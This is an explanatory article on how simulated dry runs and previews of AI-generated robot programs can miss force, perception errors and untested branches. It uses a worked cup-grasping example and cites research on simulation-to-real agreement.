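This ignores speed and any automatic stop, so it isn't a safety assessment. But both arms follow the same path until they touch something, so their previews would look identical up to that point. In augmented reality, a ghost robot passes through a real hand. Even a physics simulation shows the force only if someone has put a hand with the right stiffness in the scene. Engineers check the limits by running the real robot against a measuring device that imitates the springiness of the body part.

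### Can a preview draw force?

Simulators already calculate contact forces, so a preview could display them as arrows, colours or numbers. So far, mostly software has used this information. *LLM4Robot-Bench* uses the forces between gripper, object and support to score a task automatically, and it doesn't count closeness alone as evidence of contact. *ContactBench 1.0* can simulate the image that a touch sensor in the fingertip would produce.

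The CoRI system drew force, but participants never saw the drawing. No published study appears to have tested whether people approving a robot program notice or use a force shown in a preview. The closest evidence comes from the Python experiment, in which people found an error by looking at intermediate values beside the code. That suggests showing the force as a number could help, at least for people who know what it should be.

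An arrow for 40 newtons would be ten times as long as one for 4, so the two grips would no longer look the same. The viewer would still have to know that 40 is too much for this cup. Colouring the arrow red above a limit would solve that only if somebody had supplied the limit. The arrow could also make the force look more precise than it is, since a simulated force can be off by several newtons.

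For the cup program, the simplest display might be a label beside the gripper showing the commanded force and the range that would hold the cup without crushing it. The lower end depends on the cup's weight and friction. Someone could find the upper end by squeezing a spare cup with the real gripper, raising the force a little at a time until the cup buckles.

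## What does a preview miss about perception?

In many dry runs, line 2 of the cup program gets the cups' positions from the simulator's memory instead of a camera image. Such a run can't include perception errors, because nothing in it has to recognise or locate a cup.

Someone approving a robot program needs to see the effects of perception errors, because a correct program given a wrong position can still knock over a real cup. Fu and colleagues test programs both with true object positions and with real perception software run on images of the simulated scene, to tell planning mistakes from perception mistakes. When they trained a small model to write robot programs, they used only true positions, because perception errors can make a correct program fail and mislead the training.

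A simulated test of success can have the same flaw. Li and colleagues point out that such tests may read quantities the robot can't observe. A dry run could report that both cups are in the box when the real program could not detect this.

### What the camera can get wrong

A program can pick the wrong object, place the right object in the wrong position, overlook an object, or rely on an outdated view of the scene.

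Fu and colleagues report that the software often outlined a can of tomato sauce in the same scene when a program searched for the "alphabet soup can". When the objects' starting positions were swapped, their agent put the soup in the basket in 1 of 50 trials, although bad grasps and collisions also contributed to the failures. The programs printed in the paper take the highest-scoring match and continue, so they give no sign of a mix-up.

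A program can prevent some mix-ups by checking an object's size. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a coding agent measured every object on a table, then wrote a program that accepted a shape as a can only if its top was 4.5 to 8 centimetres wide and 5 to 30 centimetres above the table. This ruled out a ketchup bottle. A similar rule in the cup program would reject a jar lid but not a drinking glass the same size as the cups.

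Small position errors can spoil a task. In the ball-lifting task from *CoEnv*, errors of 2 to 3 millimetres per arm could prevent a firm hold. In another task, a stacked cube slid off because the arm had placed it slightly off centre. The position can also be wrong when the software outlines the object correctly. In an illustrative scene that opens Li and colleagues' survey, a gripper closes on air beside a pot's handle because the program aimed at the centre of the pot's outline.

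The cup program gives no error message when a cup is overlooked. Line 3 loops over whatever line 2 returned, so the program puts one cup in the box and finishes normally. A camera can also miss part of an object. In the task with the cans, the near wall of the basket hid the basket's floor from the camera. The flat part of the floor was only about 7 by 10 centimetres. When the program chose drop points by clearance alone, the second can got stuck on a sloping wall.

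A captured scene goes out of date if someone moves a cup after the capture, or if the arm knocks the second cup while picking up the first. The cup program observes the scene only once, and even its retry uses the stored position. The agent in *Agentic RSR* (2026) observes the scene again after moving objects, and in *RUIBench* (2026), a comparison of the interfaces through which coding agents operate robots, 54% of the programs written by Claude Code observed the scene after acting. Observing again makes a program more reliable but harder to preview, because its later moves depend on images that the camera hasn't taken yet.

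### How often the cup program would miss

Suppose the open fingers leave 15 millimetres of space on each side of a cup. If the position is off by more than that, a finger comes down on the rim. Suppose also that the camera's error in that direction, e, follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. The probability of a miss is then

P(|e| > 15) = 2 × (1 − Φ(15/10)) = 2 × (1 − 0.933) ≈ 0.13

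where Φ(15/10) is the share of the curve below 1.5 standard deviations. If the errors for the two cups are independent, the probability of missing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.134)² ≈ 0.25

About one real run in four would therefore miss at least one cup on the first attempt and trigger the retry. A dry run that uses the true positions has zero error, so repeating it will not produce a miss.

The result depends heavily on how accurate the camera is.

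| Standard deviation of the position error | Each pick misses | At least one of two picks misses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 mm | 13% | 25% |
| 15 mm | 32% | 53% |
| 20 mm | 45% | 70% |

The calculation also assumes that the errors average out to zero. If someone bumps the camera, all the positions it measures shift in the same direction. A constant shift of 10 millimetres on top of the random error would raise the risk from 13% to 31% per pick. Averaging the estimates from several cameras reduces random errors, but not an error that all the cameras share. *CoEnv* averages the estimates from two or three cameras. If three cameras had independent errors of 10 millimetres, averaging them would cut the risk to about 1% per pick.

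### Where the preview gets its positions

Which of these errors a preview can show depends on where its positions come from.

| Source of positions | Wrong object | Wrong position | Overlooked object | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scene file written by hand | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| One camera capture, shown on a screen | Visible if the viewer compares the screen with the table | Mostly hidden, because the simulated cup is misplaced too | Visible as a missing cup | Hidden |
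| The program's own perception just before the run, shown as an overlay | Visible | Visible if the error is large enough | Visible as a cup that the ghost ignores | Visible, unless something moves after the preview |

A preview built from a scene file can still show whether the program performs the right steps in the right order. One built from a camera capture includes more of the real situation but repeats the camera's mistakes, as in Schroder and colleagues' system, where the planner and the simulation share one depth camera.

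Using the program's own perception makes the preview more realistic, but the program will normally call its perception function again when it runs, so the preview and the run use separate measurements. If the camera's error changed completely from one image to the next, an approved run would still miss each cup 13% of the time, even if the previewed grasp looked perfect. If the error stayed the same, the preview would show whether the robot would miss. Real errors are usually a mixture, because a badly calibrated camera is wrong in the same way each time, while the noise in its depth readings changes.

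The program could instead reuse the positions from the preview. Then the approver would judge the positions the robot will use, but these would be wrong if somebody bumped the table before the program ran.

Software that previews paths can also miss perception errors. *RUIBench* runs the same perception code in simulation and on a real arm. Before each real motion, it tries the path on a kinematic model and checks the workspace, the tilt of the hand and the joint limits. If the perception code located a cup where there was none, these checks would still pass a smooth, reachable path to that spot.

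### When an overlay shows the error and when it hides it

If the ghost robot goes to the position the program will use and that position is wrong, its fingers close off centre on the real cup, or beside it if the error is large. The handover study by Newbury and colleagues suggests that people can use this information when the error is as large as 10 centimetres.

Registration error can hide smaller errors, and others are hard to see from some angles. At a distance of 1.5 metres, a shift of 20 millimetres directly away from the viewer changes the ghost's apparent size by only about 1%. The same shift is much easier to notice from the side.

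An overlay can also hide the error if it draws a solid virtual cup at the position the program uses. The ghost grips the virtual cup correctly, and the virtual cup may cover part of the real one. A translucent outline would leave both cups visible.

A subtler problem arises if the robot's camera and the headset rely on the same faulty measurement. Suppose a marker, a cup and the robot's base stand in a straight line. The base is 820 millimetres from the marker, but someone recorded 800.

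1. The robot's camera correctly finds the cup 300 millimetres from the marker.
2. The robot's software subtracts 300 from 800 and concludes that the cup is 500 millimetres from the base. The true distance is 520.
3. The headset has to draw a gripper 500 millimetres from the base. It uses the same recorded distance, so it draws the gripper 800 − 500 = 300 millimetres from the marker, exactly on the real cup.
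4. The real arm reaches out 500 millimetres and stops 20 millimetres short.

The two mistakes cancel out in the overlay but not on the robot. If someone measured the headset's alignment separately and correctly, the ghost would appear 20 millimetres from the cup. Touching a known point on the table with the real gripper would also reveal the faulty measurement.

### Checking again while the program runs

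Another approach is to check a program piece by piece as the robot learns more about its surroundings. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, describe a system called VeBot that does this for household robots with wheels and an arm. A language model writes the program in a small command language with instructions such as "goto" and "grasp". A compiler checks the spelling, grammar and order of the instructions and reports mistakes to the model. VeBot then compares the program with the scene:

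1. It takes the latest map of the room, the list of detected objects and the robot's own position.
2. It checks the instructions in order. Moving forward requires enough free space, "goto" requires a reachable destination, and "grasp" requires a detected object within the arm's reach.
3. It pauses at an instruction it can't judge yet, such as a condition that depends on what the robot will find on a table.
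4. The robot carries out the checked part, updates the map and the list of objects, and the checking resumes. If a destination lies in an unmapped area, the robot first drives to the nearest reachable point on the known map.
5. If an instruction would cause a collision, VeBot tells the model why, and the model rewrites that part.

In a simulated home, VeBot completed more than 88% of 35 tasks with each of five language models, while the three competing methods completed at most 57%. On a real robot in a single room, it completed 80% to 93% of 15 tasks, and the others completed at most 53%.

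These numbers probably overstate the benefit of checking the scene. The other methods generated Python, so some of the gain may come from VeBot's simpler language and clearer error messages. Nie and colleagues also counted a task as successful if the code ran without errors or runtime failures, which doesn't guarantee that the robot did what the user wanted.

For the cup program, VeBot would reject a grasp if the camera hadn't detected the cup, and it could use a new position if the cup had moved before the check. But it would accept a position that was 20 millimetres off, because it relies on the same detections as the program. It also can't respond if the cup moves between the check and the grasp. Nie and colleagues leave unexpected changes like this to future work.

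If a program is checked in pieces, the approver has no complete run to watch beforehand. They could approve each piece separately but would have to stay with the robot until the end.

### Adding noise to the simulated positions

A dry run can include position errors if the software adds a random error to every position it returns. *RUIBench*, for example, adds artificial noise to simulated sensors but not to real ones. With the 10-millimetre error assumed above, each noisy run of the cup program has a 25% chance of missing a cup, so the chance of at least one miss in ten runs is about 94%. Software could count the misses and replay one of them, so nobody would have to watch all ten runs.

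This works only if the simulated noise matches the camera's real error. If the noise were set to 5 millimetres when the real error was 10, ten runs would include at least one miss only about 5% of the time. Measuring the real error takes some work, such as placing a cup at known positions and recording what the camera reports.

The measured effects of such noise come from learned policies, which are neural networks that choose the robot's movements directly, rather than from generated programs. In *OA-WAM* (2026), training and testing a policy with true positions from the simulator raised its overall success rate from 90.5% to 93.1%, removing about a quarter of its failures. On the tests labelled "Long", success fell from 97.8% with noise of 1 centimetre and 5 degrees to 88.7% with 5 centimetres and 20 degrees. The cup program would do much worse with errors that large, probably because it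 estimates positions only once, while the policy keeps updating its estimate as the arm moves.

A policy can also learn to cope with noise. *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (2026) added noise to a simulated robot's readings during training. The highest noise level in its table lowered the success rate from 70% to 20% in the first 400 training episodes, but only from 99% to 87% in the last 400 of 2,000. A generated program doesn't adapt by itself, so noisy dry runs help only if a person or a model then changes the program, for example by having the robot look at the cup again just before grasping it.

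Small random errors don't represent every perception failure. *Play2Perfect* (2026) trained robot-hand policies with 1 centimetre of position noise, and the policies tolerated more than that in simulation. On the real robot, 18 of 60 trials failed, some because the tracking software lost the object. The researchers couldn't tell whether smaller tracking errors had caused any of the other failures. A more complete test of the cup program would sometimes omit a cup from the list or return the position of a different object.

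### Drawing what the program has detected

A preview can also outline each object the program has found and mark where the gripper's fingers will close. Fu and colleagues' interface shows the outlines and points returned by the perception software, along with the view from the robot's wrist camera. It shows them while the program runs, but someone approving the program would need them beforehand.

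For the cup program, the outlines would let someone who can't read code easily see that a jar is labeled "cup" or that one of the cups has no outline. Position errors are less obvious, since an outline can fit a cup perfectly in the camera image even if the software has misjudged the cup's distance. Depth cameras often misread clear plastic, so this could easily happen with thin plastic cups. Drawing the estimated position over the real table, as well as on the image, gives the viewer a chance to notice the error.

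No published study appears to have measured whether drawn detections help people reject faulty programs.

### Capturing the scene again

The remaining remedy is to update the scene just before the run. *RESET* did something similar after its real trials. For each one, the software rebuilt the actual layout in simulation from the first camera frame, then ran the same program there. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 95% of the 80 trials on one robot and in 90% on another.

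The robot with 95% agreement succeeded in 91% of its real trials and 97% of its simulated ones, so the outcomes would match about 89% of the time by chance. For the other robot, chance would give about 66%, so its 90% agreement is stronger evidence that the rebuilt scene captured what mattered. The test didn't include a comparison with out-of-date layouts, so it can't show how much the new capture contributed.

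Software could also compare a new camera image with the previewed scene and prompt the user to preview again if a cup had moved. The camera's error limits the sensitivity of this check. With an error of 10 millimetres in each measurement, the difference between two measurements of a stationary cup has a standard deviation of about 14 millimetres. An alarm set at 15 millimetres would go off for 29% of cups that hadn't moved. Raising it to 40 millimetres would cut the false alarms to about 0.5%, but the check would then miss many smaller shifts large enough to spoil the grasp.

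## What about the parts of the program that the previewed run never reaches?

Even with an up-to-date scene, a preview shows a single run, and a program with conditions can run in several ways. If both first grasps succeed in a dry run, the cup program skips its retry, and the simulated arm makes only four of the eight moves that the real arm might make. The approver doesn't see the other four, which include two low sweeps across the table.

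The unseen retry branch also starts from worse conditions than the rest of the program, because the gripper has just closed beside a cup and may have pushed it or tipped it over.

### How many ways a program can run

A path is one route through a program from start to finish. A program with n independent yes-or-no conditions has up to 2^n paths, and one preview shows one of them. The cup program contains a single "if", but the loop runs it once for each cup, so two cups give 2² = 4 paths and ten cups give 1,024.

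Suppose cup 2 stands 15 centimetres from cup 1, in the direction of the retry move.

| First grasp of cup 1 | First grasp of cup 2 | What the retry move does |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | It never runs |
| Succeeds | Fails | It crosses an empty table, because cup 1 is already in the box |
| Fails | Succeeds | It hits cup 2 |
| Fails | Fails | It hits cup 2, then sweeps the table again when cup 2's turn comes |

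A retry for cup 1 alone would be rare, because the sweep would probably push cup 2 away from its stored position and make the grasp of cup 2 fail too. Conditions often depend on one another like this, so 2^n is only an upper limit.

Watching all 1,024 previews is impractical. Showing both outcomes of every condition takes far fewer runs, and two can be enough if the conditions are independent. But a preview in which only cup 2 needs a retry would run every line of the program without showing the collision.

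### Repeating the dry run

If a branch runs with probability p in each dry run, and the runs are independent, the probability that N runs all miss it is

(1 − p)^N

| Chance that the branch runs | Unseen after 1 run | After 5 runs | After 20 runs | After 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 24% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

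The top row applies to the cup program if the dry runs include a camera error of 10 millimetres, which causes a missed cup in about one run in four. If a branch has a 5% chance of running each time, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A similar calculation limits what clean runs can prove. If a program fails at a rate f, it gets through N runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

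f = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14% after 20 runs without a failure, and it takes about 300 such runs to lower that limit to 1%.

All of this assumes that each run is a new sample of the conditions the real robot will meet. Li and colleagues point out that rerunning a simulation with the same random seed and settings gives the same result, so twenty such runs provide no more evidence than one. They also warn that resetting a scene only to convenient states leaves out the states in which a program most needs testing.

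If the simulation makes a condition impossible, more runs won't trigger it. In the simulator that Joy (2026) used in *Alpha*, a study of forced failures in robot tasks, a software constraint attaches the gripped block to the gripper. The block can't slip unless something weakens the constraint, so ordinary runs would never show a dropped block.

### Measuring which branches ran

Tools such as Python's "coverage" module record which parts of a program a run has used. Statement coverage is the share of lines that ran, and branch coverage is the share of "yes" and "no" outcomes that occurred across all conditions. A clean dry run of the cup program executes 8 of its 12 lines. A run in which both first grasps fail executes all 12, but the check never finds a cup in the gripper, so full statement coverage can still leave an outcome untested.

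Testing guided by such measurements comes from microchip design. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues proposed it for robots that work directly with people in *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015). In *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015), the same group tested 212 statements of code that let a humanoid robot hand an object to a person. The robot should release the object only if its three sensors show that the person is looking at it, has a hand near it and is holding it, so only one of the eight combinations of readings leads to a release.

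In 100 random simulated tests, the robot never released the object. It also never did so in another 100 tests that made sure the simulated person activated the robot. The researchers then manually built a model of the handover and used software to search it for sequences of events that would lead to the behaviour they wanted to check. Four tests derived from the model triggered every safety and function check. In one of them, the robot hit the person while its hand was moving faster than the limit of 250 millimetres per second, which someone watching all 200 earlier tests would not have seen.

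Steering the tests by hand takes work. *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) automates it with a learning algorithm that is rewarded for tests that cover more of a model of the task. The algorithm reached high code coverage on a similar task, though the researchers still had to write the model. Even measuring code coverage seems to be uncommon. *RoboDx* (2026), which plants known faults in a generated navigation program and tests whether an agent can identify them, cites evidence that robot projects test their control code only superficially.

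Coverage also can't reveal a branch that the program lacks. The cup program never checks the gripper after the retry. If that grasp also fails, the arm moves to the box with an empty gripper, opens its fingers and goes on to the next cup. A coverage report would not show that the check is missing.

### Forcing the other outcome

The most direct way to see an unvisited branch is to make its condition come true.

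1. Software runs the program normally and records the answer that each condition received.
2. It picks one answer, such as the first result of "gripper_is_empty()", and plans to reverse it.
3. It runs the program again from the same starting scene, with that answer reversed and everything else computed as before.
4. The viewer watches the new run from the reversed answer onwards.
5. Software repeats this for every other answer it recorded.

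For n answers, this takes n extra runs instead of 2^n. Two extra runs of the cup program would show both sweeps, and reversing the answer for cup 1 would send the gripper into cup 2.

Reversing the answer gives a fair preview of a faulty sensor that reports an empty gripper when it is full. The simulated gripper still holds the cup, so line 7 releases it and line 8 starts the sweep with the cup standing between the fingers. To preview a missed grasp, someone has to move the simulated cup a few centimetres so that the fingers close on air. The arm follows almost the same path either way, so in a kinematic replay the reversed answer is enough to show the low sweep.

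Forced failures need checking too, as Joy's experiments show. To imitate a slipping grip, the software weakens or removes the constraint that holds the block. Joy first drew a random number at every simulation step, 240 times a second, and the block slipped every time, whatever the chosen probability. At 27% per step, the chance of a slip within ten steps, or a twenty-fourth of a second, is 1 − 0.73^10 ≈ 96%. Joy therefore switched to one draw per lift. Another forced fault, delayed camera data, was weaker than intended. Joy requested data that was 0.56, 1.02 or 1.5 seconds old, but the software had stored only half a second, so all three settings produced the same 2.5-centimetre error in the block's height, which the grasp tolerated. The study is small, with five episodes per setting, but these mistakes are easy to make.

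A check can also report success after a failure. *BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in a benchmark for language-model agents that operate robots through ready-made skills. The agent works in a text simulator that tracks positions and objects but computes no physics. The simulator can block a route, make a movement time out, or stop a button press short of the button, and some faults are reported as successes. The benchmark pairs runs that have a forced fault with normal runs of the same task, so any difference comes from the fault. In the cup program, a false "not empty" would send an empty gripper to the box, and the program would finish normally.

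### Testing in many simulated worlds

Another approach is to run the program in several simulated worlds, so that it takes different branches. RoboEval, the benchmark in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, does this for robots that drive around buildings, fetch things and talk to people. In one task, the robot has to ask Alice in her office whether she would like lunch and, if she would, tell her to meet the user in the lobby. Alice can agree in one simulated world and refuse in another. For each world, somebody writes a temporal rule, which states what must happen and in what order. If she agrees, the trace must contain the trip to her office, the question and the message, in that order; if she refuses, it must contain the question and no message.

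The benchmark has 80 requests, made up of 16 tasks each phrased in five ways. Five models each wrote 50 programs per request. GPT-4 wrote no correct program for one request, and StarCoder, a smaller open model, wrote none for 39. *Robo-Instruct* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024) later reported that a single program had an average 84% chance of being correct with GPT-4 and 89% with GPT-4.5, both of which newer models have since replaced.

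RoboEval's method can also screen a program before it goes to the robot. The software runs it in five randomly varied worlds and asks the model for a new program if any run ends in an error. Five clean runs are little evidence by themselves, since at 95% confidence they only rule out failure rates above about 45%. (With so few runs, 3/N is too rough, so this figure uses the exact formula.)

Robo-Instruct generates the simulated world while the program runs. When a program checks whether there is an apple in the room, the simulator picks an answer at random and stores it. If the answer is no and the program then tries to pick up an apple, the program fails. Robo-Instruct runs each program 100 times and accepts it only if every run ends without an error. If each answer were a fair coin toss, a path that required five particular answers would have a 96% chance of running at least once in 100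 runs, but one that required ten would have only a 9% chance. Hu and colleagues used the method to filter training data. A small model trained on the filtered programs wrote programs that ended in errors 14% of the time, compared with 23% without this check.

Random answers help test rare branches, because they raise a 5% chance that a branch runs to about 50%. But both simulators are symbolic, so they track facts such as "the apple is in the kitchen" and have no geometry. They could run the cup program's retry if someone added the possibility of a failed grasp, but they would not detect that the gripper passed 2 centimetres above the table.

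Varying the conditions in a physical simulation also tests the geometry, but the runs are slower. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent changed the objects, their positions, mass and friction, and the arm's starting pose to look for conditions in which its robot functions failed. An agent testing the cup program this way might place the cups 15 centimetres apart, but it would find the collision only if a grasp also failed.

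### Comparing the run with a reference program

van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *EnvTrace*, judge a generated program by comparing its execution trace with that of a program known to work. Their programs control an instrument at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays, by moving samples, heating them and taking measurements. The simulator runs both programs and logs every change of a motor position or temperature with its time. Software then aligns the two logs. For tasks without heating, the score is

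score = 0.8 × (share of matching changes) + 0.2 × (timing score)

The researchers also used a strict measure that counts a program as correct only if its sequence matches exactly and its timing is close. They tested 31 models, including variants of the same model, on 116 simple tasks and 20 tasks with loops or conditions.

| | Average score, loops and conditions | Strict measure, loops and conditions |
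|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning | 91% | 48% |
| Human scientist 1 | 94% | 55% |
| Human scientist 2 | 85% | 40% |

On the simple tasks, the leading models scored above 95% on average and above 90% by the strict measure. Van der Vleuten and colleagues attribute most of the imperfect scores on the harder tasks to ambiguous requests. For example, when asked to scan a grid, GPT-5 sometimes moved in a zigzag, which is sensible because it saves motor movement. One such program scored about 0.65 (0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.871), because 60% of the changes matched and the timing scored 0.871.

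The method has the opposite weakness for branches that the run never reaches. Suppose a reference version of the cup program differed only in that its retry passed 30 centimetres above the table. In a run where both first grasps succeed, the two traces would be the same, and the program with the low sweep would get a full score. The reference would help only if software made the same grasp fail in both programs.

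van der Vleuten and colleagues also offer the simulator to users as a "pre-flight check" and load the instrument's latest recorded settings into it, so that a dry run begins where the real one will. That makes the previewed path more likely to be the real one, though it doesn't show the others.

### Listing what the preview left out

Once software has measured coverage, it can put the missing branches beside the video. For a clean run of the cup program, the list might read:

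- If the gripper is empty after the first grasp: the arm moves 20 cm to the side, 2 cm above the table, and tries again. Not shown.
- If the camera finds no cups: the robot does nothing. Not shown.

Each entry could have a button that runs the program with that outcome forced. Someone who can't read code would then learn that the retry exists and how low it goes, and could decide whether to watch it. The height should come from the trace of the forced run, because a language model's summary of the code could repeat a misleading comment.

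The list for a long program might have dozens of entries, and approvers would probably stop reading them. Software could list the branches with the smallest clearance or the highest speed first. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a list helps people catch more faults.

### Loops that wait and rules that never fire

Some programs pause until something happens. If the cup program waited for someone to put two cups on the table, a dry run with the cups already there would start immediately, and one with an empty table would never end. Neither would show what the arm does if the second cup arrives while the arm is moving. A useful preview would include separate runs in which the event happens immediately, late, or not at all.

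Endless waiting is a common fault. StarCoder's most frequent Python errors in RoboEval were time-outs, caused by programs stuck in loops. The handover robot stops waiting for a voice command or a sensor reading after a set time, but the code that handles this time-out is also hard to reach. Araiza-Illan and colleagues added tests with shorter time limits to make the simulated robot time out.

A loop can also finish in the simulator when it would not on the real robot. Van der Vleuten and colleagues describe a request to take a measurement every 20 °C while a sample heats to 200 °C. One solution sets the heater to 200 °C and waits in a loop for the temperature to pass each step. Their simulator doesn't model the heating precisely, so a dry run would probably finish on time even if the real heater stalled at 180 °C and left the program waiting.

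Trigger-action rules like those in MARCER have a related problem, since the demonstration shows only the rules whose triggers occur during it. Software could force each trigger in turn, but that would not show how the rules interact. If one rule moves any cup in the left zone to the right and another moves any cup in the right zone to the left, each looks sensible in its own preview, but together they move the same cup back and forth indefinitely.

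### Programs that call a language model while running

In some programs, a language model makes decisions during the run. Line 6 of the cup program could send a picture from the wrist camera to a model and ask whether the gripper holds a cup. The model's answer might differ between the preview and the real run, even if the pictures were almost the same. If a run includes m such calls, and each independently matches the preview with probability q, the real run follows the previewed path with probability q^m. For ten calls at 95% each, that is about 60%.

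Some systems have no program to preview because they ask the model for one action at a time. As Li and colleagues note, the transcript of such a system records only choices already made. SimEX does write programs, but it asks a model for a new one whenever a task comes in, drawing on a library of robot functions, and discards it afterwards. After ten minutes of practice on the real robot per task, it succeeded in 26 of 30 trials, compared with 3 for the best competing method. But someone who approved one program has not seen the next, even if the request is the same. Because SimEX writes each program before the arm moves, every new one could be previewed, though someone would have to approve it each time.

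When the model makes decisions during the run, one option is to save its answers from the preview and reuse them. The robot then follows the approved path but ignores anything that has changed since. The other is to limit what the model can choose. In the system that Hübel and colleagues built, the model picks from eight skills whose code developers write and test beforehand. Fixed checks run continuously during each skill and can stop it without waiting for the model, which cannot turn them off. An approver could preview every skill with forced failures, but not every order in which the model might use them. Five choices in a row allow up to 8^5 = 32,768 sequences, even before counting the objects involved.

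A call to a model can also return nothing usable. When Joy deleted required parts of a model's plans or cut the text short, the software rejected the plans and the simulated arm stayed still, so the task failed in all 15 episodes. If the same thing happened halfway through the cup program, the arm might stop with a cup in its gripper, so a preview should also test an unusable answer at each call.

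## How often does a clean dry run hold up on the real robot?

A few studies have run the same programs in simulation and on a real robot. When fixed-base arms moved solid objects around a table, programs that ran cleanly in simulation also worked on the real robot at least four times in five. Programs that did well in simulation mostly failed on the real robot when it was a humanoid or when the task involved towels or barcodes. These studies ran few trials, and Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether success in simulation transfers to the real robot.

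### The same programs on four robots

The largest of these comparisons is in *RESET*. Its developers recorded one successful demonstration of each of eight tabletop tasks, such as stacking cups, opening a drawer and sweeping with a brush. Software and a coding agent rebuilt each scene in a physics simulator and based the success test on how the demonstration ended. A second agent then spent two to eight rounds running a program there, looking at the failures and revising the code. The developers froze the final programs and ran each on 50 new simulated layouts and ten times on the real robot. They repeated the simulated rounds in the same scenes for three other robots.

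| Robot | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| xTrainer, two arms | 97% | 73 of 80 (91%) |
| Two Franka arms | 96% | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| ARX LIFT2, two arms on a lift | 80% | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid (four of the tasks) | 84% | 13 of 40 (33%) |

For the first three robots, the simulated and real success rates differ by at most six percentage points. For the humanoid the gap is 51 points, because the simulation kept its lower body fixed, while the real robot's base shifts whenever its arms move and the programs don't correct for that. The cup-stacking program succeeded on all 50 simulated layouts but in only 3 of 10 real trials. If the two overall rates applied to the same layouts, at least 61% of the humanoid's clean dry runs would have been false passes.

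### Why 95% agreement can flatter

Simulation and the real robot can have similar average success rates even if different runs succeed in each. In the paired runs from *RESET* described earlier, the simulated and real outcomes matched 95% of the time on the xTrainer and 90% on the ARX LIFT2. But always predicting success, without a simulator, would have been right 91% of the time on the xTrainer and 76% on the ARX LIFT2.

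A mismatch can be a false pass, in which the dry run succeeds and the real robot fails, or a false alarm, in which the dry run fails and the real robot succeeds. The two percentages count both kinds together, so they give only a range for how often each occurs.

| | xTrainer | ARX LIFT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 7 | 19 |
| Mismatches | 4 | 8 |
| If every mismatch was a false alarm | The dry runs caught all 7 failures | The dry runs caught all 19 |
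| If every mismatch was a false pass | They caught 3 of 7, and 4 of 77 clean runs failed (5%) | They caught 11 of 19, and 8 of 69 clean runs failed (12%) |

In the worst case, the xTrainer's dry runs matched the real outcome 95% of the time but missed more than half of the failures. Even so, the chance of failure after a clean dry run would have been 5% instead of 9% on the xTrainer, and 12% instead of 24% on the ARX LIFT2.

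### Base rates

How reliable a pass is also depends on how good the programs were to begin with. The earlier calculation for a viewer who misses some faults also applies to the dry run. The three cases in the table assume that the dry run passes every good run and 42% of the bad ones, which is the worst case for the ARX LIFT2 (8 of 19).

| Share of runs that fail on the real robot | Share of clean dry runs that then fail |
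|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 24% | 12% |
| 73% | 53% |

The last row roughly shows how an untested first draft might do. In *RESET*, programs that an agent wrote without any practice succeeded on an average of 27% of simulated layouts. With drafts like these, more than half of the clean dry runs would mislead the approver. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because poor drafts tend to fail in obvious ways that a simulator catches. But agreement measured on polished programs is weak evidence about a program that a model has just written.

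### Other programs that ran in both places

*ReSkill* (2026), by an overlapping team, also developed programs in scenes rebuilt from one demonstration each, then froze them. Over eight tasks with ten trials each, the programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. Six programs succeeded in all ten simulated trials, but none of the six did so on the real robot, where 8 of their 60 trials failed.

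Ten clean dry runs of one program are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, so worse results on the real robot could be bad luck for any single program. Sixty clean runs in a row suggest an average failure rate below about 5%, but the rate on the real robot was 13%, which is harder to attribute to luck.

Of the 18 failures on the real robot across the eight tasks, six came from perception and eight from contact, such as a block slipping while one arm passed it to the other. In the remaining four, the program's checks marked a step as finished too early or too late. The check in line 6 of the cup program could fail in the same way on a real gripper.

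*Agentic RSR* reports a similar comparison on 18 tasks. The system solved ten in simulation, and eight of those (80%) also succeeded on the real robot. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. A coding agent also watched each run and could retry or switch steps, so the 80% is the success rate with that supervision.

The same paper reports that Code as Policies succeeded 50.0% of the time in simulation and 25.6% on real robots. The real trials didn't fully match the simulated tasks, so these rates don't show that half of its successes in simulation carried over to real robots.

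Harder tasks give much worse results. Hu and colleagues tested stowing plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. A baseline that moved straight from simulation to the robot succeeded in 2 of 30 real trials. On the barcode tasks, their own robot functions also had a success rate near zero when first moved from the simulator used to develop them to a second simulator that stood in for the real robot. The success rate rose sharply after one trial in the second simulator and one repair.

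Li and colleagues describe a robotic endoscopy controller that looked sound in offline replay but completed none of 16 physical insertions. Each attempt ended in an emergency stop.

### Ranking many policies is a different job

Most research comparing simulators with real robots aims to identify the best of several learned policies with fewer real trials. SIMPLER (2024) rebuilt real robot set-ups in simulation and scored policies there. Li and colleagues report that its simulated and real results correlated strongly. Among the successors they describe, PolaRiS reports a much stronger correlation than existing simulated benchmarks. Another, RoboWorld, replaces the physics engine with a learned video model and uses a vision-language model to judge the outcome. Across eight policies, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with real results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

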